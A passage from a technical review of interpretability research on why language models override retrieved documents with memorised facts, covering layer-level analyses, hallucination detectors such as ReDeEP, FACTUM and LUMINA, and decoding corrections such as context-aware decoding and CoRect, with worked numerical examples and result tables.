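They then changed the last three feed-forward blocks at the final token position, and the answers barely changed. Adjusting 20 attention heads that favoured stored knowledge and 20 that favoured the picture had a much larger effect. In LLaVA-NeXT, the stored word normally ranked above the pictured word in 27% of cases, and adjusting these heads could raise this to 74% or lower it to 16%. The same adjustment to 100 random heads had little effect.

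So feed-forward writes can consistently favour stored knowledge and still have little influence over the answer. It is still unclear whether this holds when retrieved text is overridden, because the models usually followed the picture and most of the cases weren't overrides. The experiment also changed only the last three blocks at the final position, which wouldn't remove a stored word that reaches that position from earlier in the prompt or from a feed-forward layer in the middle of the model.

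The result is also compatible with Yang's large effects on the final layer. Ortu and colleagues counted only which of the two words had the higher logit, and changing a write can move the margin between them by several logits without changing which one leads.

With a document in the prompt, researchers have also repeated causal tracing, the method Meng and colleagues used to look for stored facts. In *From RAGs to Rich Parameters*, Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024) found that Llama and Phi models used their stored knowledge very little when given a document. Farahani and Johansson (2024) similarly found that Atlas, a retrieval model, relied more on the context than on stored knowledge when both were available. These findings make it less likely that feed-forward memory dominates in general. But the results are averages, and models follow the document most of the time, so the cases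 where they override it could still be exceptions to this pattern.

Feed-forward layers can also help a model use its context. Dassen and colleagues found longer feed-forward writes on correct citations than on incorrect ones, and *Attributing Response to Context* (2025) identified attention heads and feed-forward layers that help connect an answer to the passage that supports it. Yang's amplifiers provide causal evidence, since removing their writes made retrieval worse. Suppressing a whole band of layers may therefore remove some of the support for 1980 along with the support for 1979.

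### Why finding a fact may not show where to intervene

Many of these tests locate the layers that seem to hold or use stored knowledge, then intervene there. This strategy can be unreliable. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that the layers localisation methods identify are often not the ones where editing a fact works best.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, offer an explanation. They looked for the smallest set of layers that a subject's representation must pass through for the model to recall a fact. Their main example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model should complete with "German". The search has two stages:

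1. Take the state at Merkel's name after some layer and copy it unchanged into all later layers. The earliest layer at which the model still answers "German" is the end of the path.
2. Run the model on the same sentence about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. Then pass Merkel's state through as few layers as possible, using Gates's states at every layer in between. The layers that the model can't skip form the path.

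The researchers applied this to 2,000 facts in each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. On average, the path ended at about layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen. It had about six steps in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the initial vector for the name. The path skipped at least one layer in 33% of Llama cases and 79% of Qwen cases.

They then let the search continue into deeper layers. For 80% of the facts in Llama and 83% in Qwen, this found a different path that also led to the correct answer. These alternative paths were longer and ended much later, at about layer 14 in Llama and layer 18 in Qwen. In about a third of cases, the researchers could combine the start of one path with the end of the other.

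If recall takes several steps, changing any necessary step can change the answer, even if the layer that performs it doesn't store the fact. Hochman and colleagues suggest that this is why successful edits don't show where a fact is stored. Similarly, in an override, weakening a feed-forward layer might bring back 1980 because the layer stores 1979, because it converts 1979 into a form that later layers can use, or because it outweighs something else. A successful intervention shows that the layer affects the outcome, which may be enough for a repair, but not that the layer is the source of the wrong date.

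Huang and colleagues suspected layers roughly 60% to 85% of the way through a model, but on the paths that Hochman and colleagues found, recall at the subject's name usually finishes long before that. The deeper layers could still retrieve facts at other positions, particularly at the end of the prompt, where the model combines the subject with the question. They may often be processing an answer that earlier layers have already retrieved from memory, though.

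Redundancy also makes negative results hard to interpret. If two paths can supply 1979, removing a layer from one may change nothing, even if that path caused the override in the unmodified model. This could partly explain why changing three feed-forward blocks had so little effect in the image experiments.

Hochman and colleagues moved the output of whole layers, including attention, so the paths don't isolate feed-forward writes. Their prompts also contained no contradictory document. It's unclear whether models use the alternative paths in normal operation or only when an experiment blocks the usual one. The depth of those paths depended on the method. When the researchers stopped inserting Gates's states into the skipped layers, the average end point in Llama moved from layer 14 to layer 18.

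A single-layer test that finds no effect is therefore weak evidence against a feed-forward cause. If the model still answers 1979 after a researcher removes one feed-forward write, the next step is to remove several together and compare the result with removing the same number of similarly large writes from other layers at similar depths.

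## Detecting an override while the model generates

Since a deployed system can't calculate Yang's slope without the correct answer, several groups have built detectors that rely on the model's internal scores instead. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Collect responses that people or other models have labelled as truthful or hallucinated, and choose the feed-forward layers and attention heads whose scores best separate the two groups.
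2. Combine the chosen scores into one number.
3. Set a threshold above which the detector raises an alarm.
4. Measure its performance on responses that played no part in the first three steps.

### The ReDeEP detector

Sun and colleagues combine their two scores in a detector called ReDeEP. The Parametric Knowledge Score $P$ measures how much a feed-forward layer changes the logit-lens probabilities. The External Context Score $E$ measures how closely the generated text resembles the part of the document that an attention head focused on. The detector's score for a generated token $t$ is

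$$H(t) = \alpha \sum_{l \in F} P_t^{\,l} \;-\; \beta \sum_{(l,h) \in A} E_t^{\,l,h}$$

where $F$ is the set of chosen feed-forward layers, $A$ is the set of chosen heads, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive weights. The score for a whole response is the average over its tokens.

Suppose, as an invented example, that $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.6$, and two tokens each have feed-forward scores that add up to 0.50. If the first token's context scores add up to 0.40, its result is 0.50 − 0.24 = 0.26. If the second token's add up to 0.70, its result is 0.50 − 0.42 = 0.08. With a threshold of 0.2, only the first token triggers an alarm, although the feed-forward layers were equally active for both, so an alarm isn't proof of unusual feed-forward activity.

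Sun and colleagues run the token version during generation and use it to trigger a correction. Averaging the scores over a whole response can hide an override. If "1979" scores 0.9 and the other 99 tokens score 0.1 each, the average is only 0.108.

A second version works on chunks, which are short passages of the document and the response. For each response chunk, it finds the document chunk that a given head attends to most, then uses a separate embedding model to measure how similar the two chunks are. It also averages the feed-forward scores over the response chunk. This version can't score a chunk until the model has finished writing it.

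The table compares both versions with the best of the other methods Sun and colleagues tested. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated response scores higher than a randomly chosen truthful one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

| Model | Dataset | ReDeEP by token | ReDeEP by chunk | Best other method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | RAGTruth | 0.733 | 0.746 | 0.729 |
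| Llama-2-13B | RAGTruth | 0.818 | 0.824 | 0.809 |
| Llama-3-8B | RAGTruth | 0.752 | 0.729 | 0.709 |
| Llama-2-7B | Dolly (AC) | 0.688 | 0.795 | 0.711 |
| Llama-2-13B | Dolly (AC) | 0.723 | 0.842 | 0.721 |
| Llama-3-8B | Dolly (AC) | 0.670 | 0.735 | 0.704 |

The better version of ReDeEP scores highest in every row, but it leads by only 0.02 to 0.04 on RAGTruth. Another method, RAGAS, uses GPT-4o mini to check each statement in the response against the document and needs no access to the model's internals. RAGAS scored 0.729 on RAGTruth with Llama-2-7B.

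The best settings also varied a lot. For the token version on Llama-3-8B, Sun and colleagues used 30 of the model's 32 feed-forward layers on RAGTruth, but only one on Dolly (AC). This variation makes it hard to argue that the detector has found particular layers where stored knowledge enters. Anyone using it on a new model or task probably also needs new labelled data.

Sun and colleagues also tested each half of the formula separately. For the token version on RAGTruth with Llama-3-8B, the feed-forward scores alone reached an AUC of 0.610, the context scores alone 0.734, and the combination 0.752. In the two Llama 2 models, adding the feed-forward scores to the context scores raised the AUC by only about 0.01. The chunk version gained more, between 0.04 and 0.10. The detector's success on RAGTruth is therefore mostly evidence that hallucinated text resembles the document less, which could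 happen for many reasons besides an override. On Dolly (AC), however, the chunk version for Llama-3-8B relied almost entirely on the feed-forward score, which reached 0.733 alone.

### Detecting false citations

Dassen and colleagues tested ReDeEP's scores on citations in long reports by their two Llama models, and proposed their own detector, FACTUM. The reports averaged about 780 tokens for the 3-billion-parameter model and 1,090 for the 8-billion-parameter one. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the cited document didn't support the claim.

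A 70-billion-parameter Llama model labelled the citations. Two people checked 100 of its judgments, and their agreement with it was 0.68 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Of the smaller model's 301 labelled citations, 93 were hallucinated, as were 107 of the larger model's 572.

FACTUM uses four scores, measured at each citation's digit: the Parametric Force, Contextual Alignment and Pathway Alignment Scores, and the share of attention on the prompt's first token. In the 8B model, each attention score has 1,024 values per citation, one per head. Dassen and colleagues ranked the values by their correlation with the training labels, kept the top 25%, and condensed each score's remaining values into one feature, such as their average or their trend across layers. For the 3B model, keeping all the values worked best.

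They then trained three kinds of classifier and tested them on reports that the classifiers hadn't seen. They put ReDeEP's two scores through the same procedure, with these AUCs:

| Classifier | 3B, ReDeEP's scores | 3B, FACTUM | 8B, ReDeEP's scores | 8B, FACTUM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 0.668 | 0.715 | 0.536 | 0.737 |
| LightGBM | 0.588 | 0.682 | 0.549 | 0.693 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.610 | 0.700 | 0.613 | 0.736 |

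With logistic regression on the 8B model, ReDeEP's scores were barely better than guessing. This was its least favourable comparison, and another classifier raised the scores to 0.613, but FACTUM did better in all six comparisons. More surprisingly, perplexity, a simple measure of how improbable the generated text is under the model, reached 0.670 on the 8B model without any training. It beat ReDeEP's scores with every classifier.

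These numbers are uncertain because each of the ten test groups contained only about 11 hallucinated citations from the 8B model. Sun and colleagues also designed ReDeEP to score whole responses using selected heads and layers, whereas this test condensed each score into one feature at a single digit.

Even the best detector raised many false alarms. With logistic regression on the 8B model, FACTUM caught 69% of the hallucinated citations, but two-thirds of the citations it flagged were correct. When errors are rarer, a larger share of alarms are false. Overrides made up about 3% of all answers in the HotpotQA part of CoFaithfulQA. At that rate, a detector that catches 80% of overrides and wrongly flags 20% of other answers would flag 24 of the 30 overrides in 1,000 answers and 194 of the 970 other answers, so only 11% of its alarms would be right.

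### Why correct answers can have stronger feed-forward writes

Dassen and colleagues found that feed-forward writes were shorter for hallucinated citations than for correct ones. They should have been longer if hallucinations came from feed-forward layers adding too much stored knowledge. Sun and colleagues found higher feed-forward scores in hallucinated responses, and at least three differences between the studies could reconcile the two results.

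Detecting a wrong citation is a different task from detecting an override. In an example from Dassen and colleagues, a report gives the correct adult dose of a drug, 100 mg, but cites a document that says 10 mg instead of the one that says 100 mg. The claim is true and one of the documents supports it, so the model has cited the wrong document without overriding the evidence.

The scores also measure different things. In the earlier invented example, a feed-forward write lowered the margin by 2.0 and changed the answer, and its Parametric Knowledge Score was 0.111. If the document's answer already has a probability of 95%, a write that raises its margin by 2.0 increases that probability to about 99.3% and has a score of only 0.009. The two writes could be equally long, but the one that reinforces an answer that was already likely gets about a twelfth of the score. A model could therefore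 have long feed-forward writes on correct answers and high Parametric Knowledge Scores on wrong ones.

Finally, the stored knowledge may agree with the document, as Dassen and colleagues suggest. This would fit the numerical example, but their experiment doesn't test it because they didn't ask the models the same questions without documents. Computing both scores on the same responses, separately for facts the model knows and facts it doesn't, would help distinguish these explanations.

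Dassen and colleagues' other mechanistic claim is weaker. They argue that the smaller model cites correctly when the outputs of its attention and feed-forward layers align, while the larger model relies on the two contributing different information. But in the larger model (8B), the alignment features chosen for two of the classifiers were higher for correct citations, and only those chosen for the third were lower. The claim about the larger model rests on that third classifier, logistic regression, whose AUC was 0.001 higher than the next best.

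### Replacing probabilities with uncertainty

*SEReDeEP* (Wang, 2025) keeps ReDeEP's formula but replaces both scores with ones based on estimates of semantic entropy, a measure of how much a model's answers vary in meaning. Measuring it directly normally requires generating many answers to each question. Wang instead trains a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal state whether the entropy would be high. The new feed-forward score is the change in the probe's prediction across a layer. The new context score compares the prediction for the current token with those for the document tokens that received the most attention.

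The gains in AUC are small. On RAGTruth, the AUC fell from 0.783 to 0.782 in Llama 3, but rose from 0.699 to 0.703 in Mistral and from 0.761 to 0.784 in Qwen2.5. On HalluRAG, another dataset of labelled answers, it rose by 0.001 to 0.025. The comparison is also unclear, because ReDeEP's two original scores have an AUC of 0.727 for Llama 3 on RAGTruth in a second table in the paper, well below the 0.783 in the main results. In that second table, the feed-forward score alone does better than the context score alone (0.722 against 0.685), while Sun and colleagues found the opposite in their own tests of Llama 3 on RAGTruth. Which score matters more seems to depend on implementation details.

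Uncertainty may also be a poor signal for detecting overrides. The usual test keeps only questions that the model answers consistently, so its answers from memory have low semantic entropy. A contradictory document may make the model less certain, but an uncertainty-based detector could easily miss an override when the model confidently repeats 1979.

### Using a small model to check a larger one

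ReDeEP and FACTUM need access to the internals of the model that wrote the response, which rules out most commercial models. In *InterpDetect*, Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025) read the internals of a different model instead. They fed questions, documents and finished answers to Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, and computed ReDeEP's chunk scores for every layer and head, which gave 476 scores per sentence. A classifier trained on 7,799 labelled sentences predicted which sentences were hallucinated. The detector flagged an answer if it contained at least one such sentence, so a single error was not averaged away.

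The questions were about companies' financial reports. On answers written by Qwen itself, the detector had a recall of 90% and a precision of 64%. On answers by GPT-4.1 mini, it had a recall of 94% and a precision of 63%, which is consistent with the detector catching 78 of 83 hallucinated answers and raising 46 false alarms. When asked directly whether the answers were faithful, GPT-5 caught only 66% of the hallucinations, but 92% of the answers it flagged were hallucinated. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was similar for the two, at 75.4% for the detector and 76.9% for GPT-5.

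The detector therefore transfers to another model's text, at least on this kind of question. It can't establish why GPT-4.1 mini made an error, though, because it measures how Qwen processes GPT-4.1 mini's answer. The transfer may also depend largely on the text itself, since the context score uses a separate embedding model to compare sentences from the answer and the document. Tan and colleagues don't report how well that comparison performs without Qwen's internal scores.

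Feed-forward scores were higher on hallucinated sentences in nearly every layer of Qwen, and the differences were larger in later layers, as Sun and colleagues had found in Llama. But the context scores no longer correlated with how strongly a head copies tokens, so that part of their explanation didn't hold for Qwen. Many of the errors have nothing to do with stored facts. In one example, Qwen divides −2,161 by 10,327 and reports a growth rate of −20.7%. The result should be −20.9%, so at least part of the error is failed arithmetic.

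Detection can also be slow, even with a small model. Computing the scores took an average of 42 seconds per example, partly because the method applies the logit lens throughout the model. Tan and colleagues suggest that applying it to the later layers alone might be enough.

### Comparing the document with a random one

*LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025) runs the model on the response twice, once with the retrieved document and once with an unrelated one. If the model is using the retrieved document, swapping it should change the next-token probabilities. This is closer to a causal test than measuring attention is, because it changes the evidence and measures the effect. It also does not require choosing layers or heads.

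To compare the two sets of probabilities, Yeh and colleagues use the tokens' embeddings, which are vectors that represent the tokens in the model. With their default settings, the context score simplifies to

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \mu_{\text{doc}} - \mu_{\text{random}} \rVert^2$$

where each $\mu$ is the average embedding of all tokens, weighted by their probabilities, after scaling every embedding to length one. In practice they use only the 100 most probable tokens.

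This measure could understate the document's effect when the competing answers are similar. Suppose the model would answer 1980 with certainty given the right document and 1979 with certainty given a random one. If the embeddings of the two years have a cosine similarity of 0.8, the score is only 0.2, whereas two unrelated words with a similarity of zero would give a score of 1. Stored knowledge and documents often disagree about details such as years.

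The second score measures how late in the model the final prediction forms. At each layer, it compares the logit-lens probability of the top token with that token's final probability, giving more weight to later layers and adjusting for how uncertain each layer's prediction is. Yeh and colleagues treat late formation as a sign that the model is adding stored knowledge. But the score doesn't distinguish what feed-forward layers add from what attention adds, and a word copied from the prompt can also appear late, as "plasma" did in GPT-2.

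The detector subtracts the context score from the stored-knowledge score, with equal weights. To check what the scores measure, Yeh and colleagues tested four predictions. For example, giving the model documents should raise the context score and lower the stored-knowledge score. All four predictions held in every model they tried. Most other studies skip these sensible checks, but the stored-knowledge score could also pass them if it measured difficulty, since predicting an answer is usually harder without a document.

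The table gives AUCs for this detector, ReDeEP and a simple measure of uncertainty, all from the same study.

| Model | Dataset | ReDeEP | LUMINA | Uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | RAGTruth | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Llama-2-13B | RAGTruth | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3-8B | RAGTruth | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Mistral-7B | RAGTruth | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Llama-2-7B | HalluRAG | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
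| Llama-2-13B | HalluRAG | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Mistral-7B | HalluRAG | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

On RAGTruth, LUMINA's advantage over ReDeEP is modest, and it disappears for Llama-3-8B. The gains on HalluRAG look much larger, but the paper's precision and recall imply a test set of 79 responses per model, with only 10 to 20 hallucinations. For Llama-2-7B, the uncertainty measure does nearly as well as LUMINA on HalluRAG.

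LUMINA is easier to deploy than the other detectors. It needs no training, takes less than a second for a response of about 150 tokens, and can use one model to check another's answers, including answers by GPT-4. However, it needs at least the part of the response written so far, and someone has to choose a threshold.

Yeh and colleagues had GPT-5 classify 100 of the detector's mistakes. Summaries accounted for 64% of the missed hallucinations, because most of their text followed the document and kept the average score low. GPT-5 attributed 32% of the false alarms to incorrect labels and 24% to poor documents. When the document was poor, the model may have been right to use its own knowledge.

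### Which words should count

Averaging over every token also mixes words that carry facts with words that don't. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *TPA* that a model has to rely on stored knowledge for words such as "the" and "of", but that the same reliance would be suspicious for a name. They divide the probability of each generated token among seven sources, including the document, the question and the feed-forward layers, then group the results by part of speech.

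A feed-forward layer's contribution is the probability of the generated token after the layer's write minus its probability before the write. Unlike the Parametric Knowledge Score, this difference can be positive or negative, so it shows whether the layer raised or lowered the probability of 1979. It doesn't show whether 1979 came from memory, since a layer may amplify an answer that attention brought in.

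The two warning signs that Lu and colleagues highlight are a low contribution from the document to nouns and a high contribution from the model's final rescaling step to numbers. Neither is about feed-forward layers. The second is also hard to interpret because their version of the logit lens leaves out the rescaling at earlier layers, so it may attribute to the final step information that earlier layers supplied.

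### From hallucination to override

All of these detectors are built to detect hallucinated responses or citations, many of which aren't overrides. Identifying an override also requires knowing whether the answer came from memory. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) treats this as a separate question from whether the document supports the answer, because memory and the document can agree. If the model learned the date 1980 in training and the document also gives 1980, checking the answer against the document can't show which source the model used.

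Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained a detector directly on whether a model had recalled a name from training or read it in the supplied text. They first tested whether the model could supply a name that was missing from a Wikipedia passage. If it could, they left the name out, so the model had to recall it. If it couldn't, they kept the name in, so the model had to read it. This produced about 24,000 to 27,000 labelled examples for each of three models without human annotation.

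Their best probe distinguished recall from reading with an F1 score of 0.92 to 0.93 at the first generated token and about 0.95 to 0.96 at the end of the name. Classifiers that saw only the text of the passages reached about 0.65 to 0.68, so differences in wording explain only part of the result. But the passage contains the name in every reading example and in no recall example, so the probe might detect whether the answer is available in the prompt rather than whether the model used it. In an override, the prompt contains an answer but the model gives a different one. The probes transferred without retraining to an existing benchmark of contradictory statements, which makes this concern less serious.

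*The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) compares models' internal states on documents that were in their training data and documents that weren't. It states explicitly that a signal that differs between the two groups may still be of little use for judging a single response. A model can read a familiar document from the prompt without recalling it from training, so detecting familiarity isn't enough to identify an override.

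The detectors differ in what they need:

| Detector | Labels needed | Model internals needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReDeEP (Sun and colleagues) | Hallucinated and truthful responses | The model that answered |
| FACTUM (Dassen and colleagues) | Correct and hallucinated citations | The model that answered |
| SEReDeEP (Wang) | Semantic entropy for the probes, hallucination labels for the weights | The model that answered |
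| InterpDetect (Tan and colleagues) | Hallucinated and truthful sentences | A small open model |
| LUMINA (Yeh and colleagues) | None for the score, some to set a threshold | Any suitable open model |
| Source probe (Brink and colleagues) | Recalled and read answers, generated automatically | The model that answered |

A fair test of override detection would check whether the detector can distinguish conflict questions on which the model overrode the document from those on which it followed the document. None of these studies reports such a test, although the benchmark of contradictory statements that Brink and colleagues used comes close.

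For short factual questions, we can also detect an override without looking at the model's internals by asking the question without the document, as researchers do when they build a test. If the model consistently answers 1979, and another model confirms that the document supports 1980, then an answer of 1979 with the document present is an override. This check takes several extra runs, and for a long report, someone would first have to turn each claim into a question. It doesn't show which layers to change, but it could supply labels for training an override detector.

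## Changing feed-forward writes during generation

If a model overrides retrieved text, an engineer can try to correct its answers during generation, without retraining it. The available methods act on the final logits, whole feed-forward layers, one component of each feed-forward write, a few neurons, or the residual stream.

### Context-aware decoding

The simplest correction leaves the model's internals alone. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding, which runs the model twice at each step, with and without the document, and combines the logits:

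$$z = (1+\alpha)\,z_{\text{doc}} - \alpha\,z_{\text{no doc}}$$

The adjustment moves each token's logit further in the direction the document moved it. With $\alpha = 0$, the model behaves normally. Shi and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$ for knowledge conflicts and $\alpha = 0.5$ for summaries.

In the invented example, the model ends with logits of 1.4 for 1980 and 2.4 for 1979. Suppose that without the document they would be 0.0 and 3.0. With $\alpha = 1$, the logit of 1980 becomes 2 × 1.4 − 0.0 = 2.8 and that of 1979 becomes 2 × 2.4 − 3.0 = 1.8, so the model answers correctly. The method works the same way whichever component favoured 1979, so it is a useful baseline for methods that target feed-forward layers.

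On NQ-Swap, context-aware decoding raised LLaMA-30B's accuracy from 9.6% to 37.7%. FLAN-T5 11B, which already followed most documents, improved from 73.0% to 77.1%, but its accuracy on the unedited passages fell from 85.5% to 82.5%.

A loss like this can happen when the document agrees with what the model knows. Suppose the logit of 1980 is 4.5 without the document and 5.0 with it. The document also mentions 1985 for some other reason, which raises the logit of 1985 from 0.0 to 3.0. With $\alpha = 1$, 1980 ends at 5.5 and 1985 at 6.0. The method favors the token whose logit the document raised most, so 1985 wins even though 1980 had the higher logit both with and without the document.

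In *Two Views, Two Strengths*, Lee, Park and Lim (2026) measured this trade-off on six models with up to 14 billion parameters. Context-aware decoding raised the average score by 7.8 points on passages that contradicted a memorised fact and lowered it by 2.1 points on ordinary passages, where it turned 7.1% of the models' correct answers into wrong ones. Doubling its strength increased the loss on ordinary passages to 7.7 points.

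They explain that the run without the document removes both the passage and the instruction to use it. They therefore contrast the normal run with two others, one that keeps the passage but tells the model to ignore it, and one that keeps the instruction but uses a passage from a different question. Changing the instruction mostly matters when the passage contradicts the model's memory, so they give the first contrast twice the weight. This gained 7.2 points on contradictory passages and 0.8 on ordinary ones, but it made 3.7% of the correct answers wrong and requires a third run for every token.

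*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) tries to protect answers that are already right by deciding at each step whether to apply the contrast. In tests by Lee and colleagues, it averaged 3.8 points below their own method, or only about 0.2 points above the unmodified models, so the protection seems to have removed most of the contrast's benefit too.

Context-aware decoding did much worse on one group of questions in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026). Qwen2.5-7B never answered these questions correctly without the context but answered them correctly 89.5% of the time with it. Context-aware decoding cut this to 77.5% with $\alpha = 0.25$ and to 25.75% with $\alpha = 1$, even though the right answers came from the context that the method is supposed to favour. A score that gives partial credit for matching words fell less, from 93.3 to 49.7, so some of the loss may come from changes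 in wording.

### Weakening layers when a detector fires

Sun and colleagues turned their ReDeEP detector into a correction called AARF, short for Add Attention Reduce FFN. For each token, the system computes the detector's score $H(t)$. If the score is at or below a threshold $\tau$, the model continues normally. If it is above $\tau$, the system rescales two sets of writes before the model chooses the token:

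$$a_{l,h} \rightarrow c_A\, a_{l,h} \;\text{ for } (l,h) \in A, \qquad u_l \rightarrow c_F\, u_l \;\text{ for } l \in F$$

Here $a_{l,h}$ is the write of attention head $h$ in layer $l$, $A$ contains the chosen copying heads and $F$ the chosen feed-forward layers. The factor $c_A$ is above 1 and $c_F$ is between 0 and 1. Sun and colleagues used $c_A = 5$ and $c_F = 0.2$ on RAGTruth, and $c_A = 2$ and $c_F = 0.5$ on Dolly (AC).

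In the invented example, the late feed-forward write adds −0.6 to the logit of 1980 and +1.4 to the logit of 1979. Halving this write ties the two years at 1.7. If one of the chosen heads had contributed 0.3 to the logit of 1980, doubling that head's write would put 1980 ahead, at 2.0 against 1.7. Multiplying the feed-forward write by the stronger RAGTruth factor of 0.2 puts 1980 ahead without any change to the heads, at 1.88 against 1.28.

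Scaling works here whether the layer supports 1979 or suppresses 1980, because it shrinks both effects. It also shrinks everything else the layer writes, which could do a lot of damage if $F$ is large. If AARF weakens the same 30 layers that the token-level detector used for Llama-3-8B on RAGTruth, it cuts nearly all of the model's feed-forward writes to a fifth of their size whenever it is triggered. Yang's results on weakening early layers suggest this would be harmful.

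The evidence that AARF works is weak. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o choose the more truthful answer from each pair, one from the unmodified model and one from the model with AARF. They conclude that AARF reduces hallucinations "to a certain extent". But they labelled the two answers "AARF" and "Baseline" in the prompt, so the judge could tell which one came from the new method. They also instructed the judge that ties were generally unnecessary, which pushes it to choose between answers that may be equally good.

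The comparison also includes no other correction, such as context-aware decoding, and doesn't test weakening randomly chosen layers. AARF changes attention and feed-forward writes together, so even a clear win wouldn't show that the feed-forward change helped. I consider AARF a reasonable proposal that still needs to be tested on conflict questions, with the two changes applied separately.

### Removing the part of a write that opposes one token

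CoRect, the method that Ma and colleagues built on their observation that correct answers often lose their lead, makes a narrower change. It first guesses which token the document supports, then removes only the part of each feed-forward write that lowers that token's logit. At each step it works as follows:

1. Run the model on the full prompt, and again on a prompt that contains only the instruction.
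2. Apply the logit lens to the last few layers of both runs (ten for question answering). Score each token by how much its log-probability is higher in the full run, averaged over those layers.
3. Take the highest-scoring tokens and add a bonus for each according to how much attention the last layer pays to places where it appears in the context. The winner becomes the target.
4. Find every feed-forward layer whose write has a negative dot product with the target's row of $W_U$, and change that write.

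If $w$ is the target's row, the changed write is

$$u_l' = u_l - \alpha\,\frac{u_l \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w \qquad \text{when } u_l \cdot w < 0$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the layer's direct effect on the target's logit. Setting $\alpha = 2$ reverses the effect, so a write that lowered the logit by 0.6 now raises it by 0.6.

CoRect's second run leaves out both the question and the document, whereas context-aware decoding leaves out only the document. If the question alone makes the model recall 1979, then 1979 also scores well in step 2, and the attention bonus has to separate it from 1980. That should work if only 1980 appears in the document. If both years appear, CoRect might choose 1979, the wrong answer, and remove whatever opposes it.

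### The same override under each correction

Suppose CoRect correctly chooses 1980. In the invented example, its effect depends on the strength:

| Correction | 1980 | 1979 | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.4 | 2.4 | 1979 |
| Context-aware decoding, $\alpha = 1$ | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1980 |
| Feed-forward write scaled by 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.7 | Tie |
| CoRect, $\alpha = 1$ | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1979 |
| CoRect, $\alpha = 2$ | 2.6 | 2.4 | 1980 |

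At its normal strength, CoRect restores the 0.6 of support that 1980 had lost but doesn't remove the 1.4 that the layer added for 1979, so the model still gives the wrong year.

If the two effects are reversed, the layer subtracts 1.4 from 1980 and adds 0.6 to 1979. The model then ends with 0.6 for 1980 and 1.6 for 1979, the same margin of −1.0 as before. Halving the write again gives a tie, this time at 1.3, but CoRect with $\alpha = 1$ now succeeds, with 2.0 for 1980 and 1.6 for 1979. Two overrides with the same margin can therefore need different corrections, so it is useful to know whether a layer supports the memory answer or suppresses the document's.

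If attention heads produced the wrong answer and the feed-forward layer wrote nothing relevant, scaling the layer's write or applying CoRect to it would not help. Context-aware decoding could still help because it uses only the model's outputs.

The table also assumes that the change along $w$ does not affect the logit for 1979. But the rows of $W_U$ for two years are probably similar, so raising one logit would also raise the other. If the two rows have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.8, CoRect with $\alpha = 1$ raises the logit for 1980 by 0.6 to 2.0, and the logit for 1979 by 0.48 to 2.88. With $\alpha = 2$, the logits are 2.6 for 1980 and 3.36 for 1979. The strength $\alpha$ would have to exceed 8 for 1980 to have the higher logit. If the override comes from one layer, CoRect should therefore have the most trouble with conflicts between similar answers, such as dates.

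### What a negative component shows

Ma and colleagues treat a negative dot product as a sign that a layer is suppressing the document's answer with stored knowledge. This criterion is weak. A vector pointing in a random direction has a 50% chance of a negative dot product with any $w$, so many layers will qualify whether or not they hold a relevant fact. A layer could also qualify by lowering the logits of all years, or of most of the vocabulary, which needn't change the ranking. And the criterion doesn't account for the memory answer, so a layer that raises the logit of 1979 by 1.4 without lowering the logit of 1980 doesn't qualify.

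To check CoRect's choice of layers, Ma and colleagues used causal tracing, Meng and colleagues' method for studying stored facts, to find layers where restoring the model's original state made the correct answer less likely. CoRect had selected over 70% of these layers, but selecting half the layers at random would include about 50% of them. Causal tracing here also restored the state after a whole layer, including what attention had written, so it did not isolate the feed-forward writes.

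CoRect removes negative contributions and keeps positive ones, so it can also help when there is no suppression overall. Suppose 16 layers each lower the logit of 1980 by 0.2 and another 16 each raise it by 0.2. Their net effect is zero, but CoRect cancels only the reductions and so raises the logit by 3.2. An increase of that size could reverse many overrides, including those that attention heads cause.

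In arguing for the method, Ma and colleagues assume that a change to the residual stream reaches the output more or less intact. Every patch is a positive multiple of $w$, so under this assumption the patches together add one positive multiple of $w$ to the final state. This raises the target token's logit, which is close to what decoding methods do. If later layers transform the patches instead, the logit is no longer guaranteed to rise.

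At strengths ($\alpha$) above 1, CoRect is ordinary steering, since it pushes the model towards a chosen token instead of just removing suppression. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this and call it active promotion. They used $\alpha = 1$ in all their main experiments, and accuracy on Natural Questions peaked there and was lower at 2. This is some evidence for using a moderate correction, but it doesn't establish that $\alpha = 1$ separates removing suppression from steering, because even at 1 the total bonus can be larger than any real suppression.

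### How well CoRect works

The table gives exact-match accuracy on NQ-Swap and the average over six datasets, including NQ-Swap, for the four models that Ma and colleagues tested. CAD stands for context-aware decoding.

| Model | NQ-Swap, unmodified | NQ-Swap, CAD | NQ-Swap, CoRect | Average, unmodified | Average, CAD | Average, CoRect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 60.67 | 80.10 | 79.32 | 63.08 | 66.62 | 68.50 |
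| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.54 | 79.37 | 80.15 | 66.89 | 67.84 | 72.95 |
| Mistral-7B | 44.51 | 65.72 | 70.37 | 47.28 | 51.53 | 59.03 |
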